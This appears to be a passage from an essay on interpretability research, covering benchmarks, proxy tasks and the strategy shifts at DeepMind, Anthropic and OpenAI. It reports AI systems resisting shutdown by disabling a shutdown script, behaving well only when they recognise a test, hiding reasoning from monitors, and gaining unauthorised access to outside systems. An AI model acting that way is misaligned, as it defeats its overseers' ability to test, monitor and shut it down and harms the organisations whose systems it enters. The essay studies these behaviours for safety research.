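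The lesson from speech recognition applies best to interpretability. Linguists and engineers had argued for years about whether to use rules or statistics until they tested both on the same recordings. In 2025 researchers did much the same with sparse autoencoders and simple baselines, and Google DeepMind's team changed its plans within months. In both cases the test measured something that people on the losing side also wanted. A faithfulness score is less likely to end an argument, because researchers still disagree about which kind of ablation to use and what a good score means.

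HANS is harder to copy. McCoy and colleagues knew the right answer to every sentence they wrote, so they could design cases where a shortcut would fail, but nobody can do that for an unknown circuit in an ordinary model. The nearest substitute is a case where a method ought to fail, such as a network with random weights.

Interpretability benchmarks are also too small for some of the remedies that work elsewhere. Ai2 needed results from 100 models to separate two abilities, and we would learn very little from a similar analysis of the eight circuit methods in the MIB competition. DARPA secured entrants by offering grants, but MIB has no comparable way to get researchers to enter.

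The monoculture is the least likely part of this history to repeat soon. It needed a method that kept improving with more computing power, and companies willing to pay for it. No method for finding circuits is in that position, and which one works best still depends on the task and the measure. Commercial pressure could also distort interpretability scores if it grew. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks highlighted for today's AI models serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. Interpretability scores don't yet help sell products, so companies have less reason to use them for marketing.

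GLUE scores rose largely because pretrained models got bigger and better. Scores in auditing games can rise in the same way when a stronger AI agent does the investigating, even if the interpretability tools stay the same. A leaderboard that let entrants choose their own agent would favour those with the best model. AuditBench avoids this by testing every tool with the same agent, but its results may not hold for a better one.

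## How researchers judge the move to measured tasks

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why their team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They want the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, where AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They now judge their research by measurable tasks connected to that goal and recommend that other interpretability researchers do the same.

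### Proxy tasks and long-term goals

A focused project of this kind starts from a problem that the team expects someone will have to solve before AGI arrives, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers. The team calls this problem the project's North Star. The models that matter most don't exist yet, so researchers also need a proxy task they can try on current models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make them more confident they had made progress towards the North Star.

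Reconstruction error failed this test because the team saw no clear goal behind it. The auditing game did better because investigators have to learn something true about a model to win. A proxy task can also be a single prediction. The IOI researchers did much of what the team recommends when they predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors, though the team would also ask how the result bears on safety.

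The team warned that a proxy becomes misleading if researchers optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that only recognises a model thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and to change the task when that happens. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to notice the problem. If the goal concerns future models, researchers may not be able to see the problem until those models exist.

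### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately behaved well in them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Nanda (2025) describes the method as simple in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind post. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", as with difference in means in AxBench. When they removed this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

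The DeepMind team concluded that a partial and rather crude understanding of the model was enough to repair a safety test that had stopped working. The team also found that directions from SAEs did no better than the simple difference, although it would have expected SAEs to help with such an abstract concept. It considered the problem new, because before 2025 researchers had seen only minor signs that models noticed tests.

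The 8% is only a rough measure of how the model behaves in real use. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because the direction might contain ideas related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it might then make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. It also asked whether the direction might instead represent fictional scenarios. Anyone using this as a proxy task would have to watch for methods that merely stopped the model from mentioning tests, because those could look equally successful.

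### Simple methods and short deadlines

The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. It had found that interpretability researchers, including its own members, were too fond of elaborate techniques.

Its example is an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own model. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems when it received notice that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly instructed not to resist. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the behavior came from confusion over two instructions it could not follow together, although it had looked like self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did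 not need to examine its activations.

The explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The DeepMind team could not investigate why because it had no access to those models' internals.

The team also allows projects driven by curiosity, but with a deadline. Researchers explore freely for a set period, ideally two weeks, then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once. Nanda gave the training transcripts of Gemini 3 as an example of a good place to explore, because they contained a lot of strange behaviour. Because most ideas don't work, he wants people to find out quickly when theirs isn't working.

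### How a proxy task differs from a leaderboard

A proxy task and a leaderboard both give researchers a result to improve. Researchers choose a proxy task for one project and can replace it within days, and nobody else has to use it, whereas a leaderboard keeps the same tasks for months or years and is useful only if several groups work on them. The DeepMind team stressed that a proxy task is not a benchmark for researchers "to blindly optimise".

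If many researchers followed the team's advice to look for neglected problems, where easy discoveries remain, they would probably spread out over more topics. In late 2025, for example, the team thought a researcher could have a large impact much more easily by studying models that reason step by step than by studying SAEs. The team also accepts a wider range of methods than the field traditionally did, including reading a model's written reasoning and supplying the first words of its reply to see how it continues.

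However, researchers could end up studying a narrower range of models. The team holds projects on toy networks, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models with planted behaviours to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not appear in leading models. All three teams in the circuit track of the 2025 MIB competition used GPT-2 Small. Researchers outside the companies can't examine the internals of Gemini or Claude, so following the advice means using larger open models, which cost more to run. The team replies that simple methods need less computing power than elaborate ones.

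The main drawback of separate proxy tasks is that nobody can compare the results, which was also a problem with the early circuit studies.

Groups can also pick tasks that make their methods look good, especially since the DeepMind team allows exploratory researchers to choose a task after making a discovery. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one task. A researcher who tries it on ten unrelated tasks has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one apparent success. A benchmark with fixed tasks prevents this, provided that researchers report their results on every task.

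A successful proxy task can become a benchmark. The auditing game began as a single exercise, and AuditBench turned the idea into a fixed set of models. Once researchers had scored some tools on those models, they had a reason to test newer tools on them too.

### Whether measured tasks discourage discovery

One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance what they will be good for. The commenter's example was Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out, and who would have done even worse if he had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. The commenter thought AI research had already made a similar mistake, when the rise of deep learning led researchers to put aside the study of cognition for goals that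 were easier to measure. But the commenter admitted that such stories are easy to construct afterwards. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which could still reduce the risks from AI substantially.

The DeepMind team accepted part of the objection. Its members agree that some people should do curiosity-driven research but disagree about how much the field needs. They believe researchers currently do too much of it because they enjoy it. But they found it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people were pursuing complete reverse engineering, so their advice about where the next researcher should go rests on an impression of what everyone else is doing.

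The long study behind *Zoom In* and the unexpected backup heads in the IOI circuit give the objection some support. A two-week deadline would not have ruled out either project, because the team lets people continue if they see signs of progress. But a researcher who had found only a few puzzling neurons after two weeks might well have stopped. On the other hand, deadlines are meant to prevent unproductive stretches like the DeepMind team's first months with SAEs.

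Jack Lindsey takes a middle position, according to the DeepMind post. His group starts with an interesting question or behaviour, such as why a model recognises tests, and tries features, probes and steering until it works out what is happening. He finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thinks his five-person group is unusually successful at exploration, partly because of its good judgement and choice of neglected problems. The team doubts that many of the post's readers could safely relax the deadlines in the same way.

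### Whether understanding can have a score

Another objection is that leaderboards can't advance understanding the way they advanced prediction. In most of machine learning, a public score quickly eliminates bad ideas, so researchers can make progress even with weak statistics. No score shows that researchers understand a network's internals, so interpretability researchers with equally weak statistics can fool themselves for a long time. Critics compare the danger to an experiment that applied standard neuroscience techniques, including ablation, to an old microprocessor. The chip's design was fully known, yet the techniques produced plausible accounts that missed how it worked.

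Models with known mechanisms are the obvious response, as one of InterpBench's developers argued. But because these models are trained unrealistically, a higher score on InterpBench deserves less trust than one on an ordinary question-answering test.

This is a good argument against treating any leaderboard as a measure of understanding, but a weaker one against using benchmarks to judge whether a method is useful. The comparisons of SAEs with simple baselines changed what a large team worked on, even though researchers had not agreed on how to score understanding.

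Some critics think that researchers who pursue both usefulness and understanding will end up neglecting understanding. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort than prompting but have to compete with it on the same task. Researchers may then keep whatever raises the score and stop asking what they have learned about the model. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the critics' main example. Nobody can trace a phrase in an NLA's explanation of an activation to a particular part of that activation. The NLA might also make inferences, so it could report that a model suspects it is being tested when the activation contains no such suspicion. These critics conclude that NLAs provide neither a real mechanistic explanation nor a dependable safety tool.

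The first part of that conclusion is fair, but the second is too pessimistic, because NLAs raised agents' success rate in a blind exercise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used them while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They confirmed these cases with independent methods. NLAs sometimes produce false details, but they can still supply good leads as long as somebody checks them. The critics' broader worry about incentives is harder to test, since it concerns projects that researchers never start.

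### The case for aiming at full understanding

A member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the older goal of full understanding in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. The essay also argues that full understanding would be more likely to apply to future systems, because researchers who know why a safety technique works can better predict when it will fail.

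The OpenAI researcher agrees that a field struggles to progress if it can't tell good work from bad, but argues that ambitious interpretability already has demanding tests. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. However, a paper that uses a stricter test may report a result no more impressive than older ones, so people have little reason to write it. The researcher proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

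Its main evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. The circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,600 channels in all. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also passes a slightly stricter faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of over similar sentences.

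These circuits come from new models that OpenAI trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with GPT-2 Small is not a fair test of the methods. The essay acknowledges this and adds that random neurons from the new models are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. It suggests that further work could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

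One commenter doubted that the goal was coherent. A large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind, and to answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Backup heads make this difficult in practice. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to give better-supported answers to particular questions. But the commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, so the practical disagreement may be small.

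The two camps agree more about measurement than their titles suggest. The DeepMind team judges an insight by whether it helps with a task that matters for safety, while the OpenAI researcher judges an explanation by how simply and faithfully it accounts for the network. A leaderboard such as MIB's circuit track fits the OpenAI researcher's aim better, but a high score on it still falls well short of full understanding.

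### Anthropic's new priorities

In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. The team now focuses on monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to its thinking. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, companies will depend more on tools that read activations, and they will have less reason to try reading the written reasoning first, which worked well in the shutdown experiment.

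Real incidents are another reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A leaderboard can't show whether the model still believed it was in a simulation, which matters a great deal in such cases, but blind exercises can indicate how far to trust investigators' tools.

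The team still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Lindsey describes new work that studies thinking at several levels of abstraction, so it need not start from neurons or features. Anthropic also highlights studies of how its models represent emotions, and of an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts that do not appear in the output. The team has therefore both changed the questions it asks about models and paid more attention to immediate uses.

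### Why both teams changed

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have two of the best-known interpretability teams, but their apparent agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because they did not reach their views independently. Nanda used to work at Anthropic, and Lindsey and several of his colleagues commented on a draft of the DeepMind post, which used their own work as its main example. The 2025 study of SAE probes also links the two teams. Of its two lead researchers, Josh Engels is one of the eight people who wrote the DeepMind post, and Subhash Kantamneni helped lead Anthropic's work on NLAs.

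Both teams are also explaining their own choices. They know things outsiders can't, such as which projects failed without producing a paper. The DeepMind team's admission that it made significant tactical errors with SAEs is fairly credible because it doesn't flatter the team, but its belief that proxy tasks would have made it much faster is a guess. The team denies that it changed course to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. Even so, both employers have practical uses for tools that monitor and repair their models, and a university group might weigh basic research differently.

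Benchmarks can explain only part of the change. Comparisons with baselines helped persuade the DeepMind team to give SAEs lower priority, but MIB came out a month after that decision and can't have caused it. In its December post, the team also cited rapid progress in AI. Nanda said researchers could now study problems such as test awareness in real models, which had not been possible a year earlier. Lindsey's update begins with what safety work needs today. Current safety needs and new research opportunities are hard to separate as causes, because more capable models create both.

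A bad benchmark result is a good reason to drop a method but a weaker reason to drop a goal. A team that still wanted to understand networks completely could have looked for a better method after the poor results for SAEs, as OpenAI's researchers did with sparse circuits. DeepMind and Anthropic changed their goals as well as their methods, and both put most weight on making advanced AI safe soon enough. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of how urgent they consider that problem than of how benchmarks affect a field.
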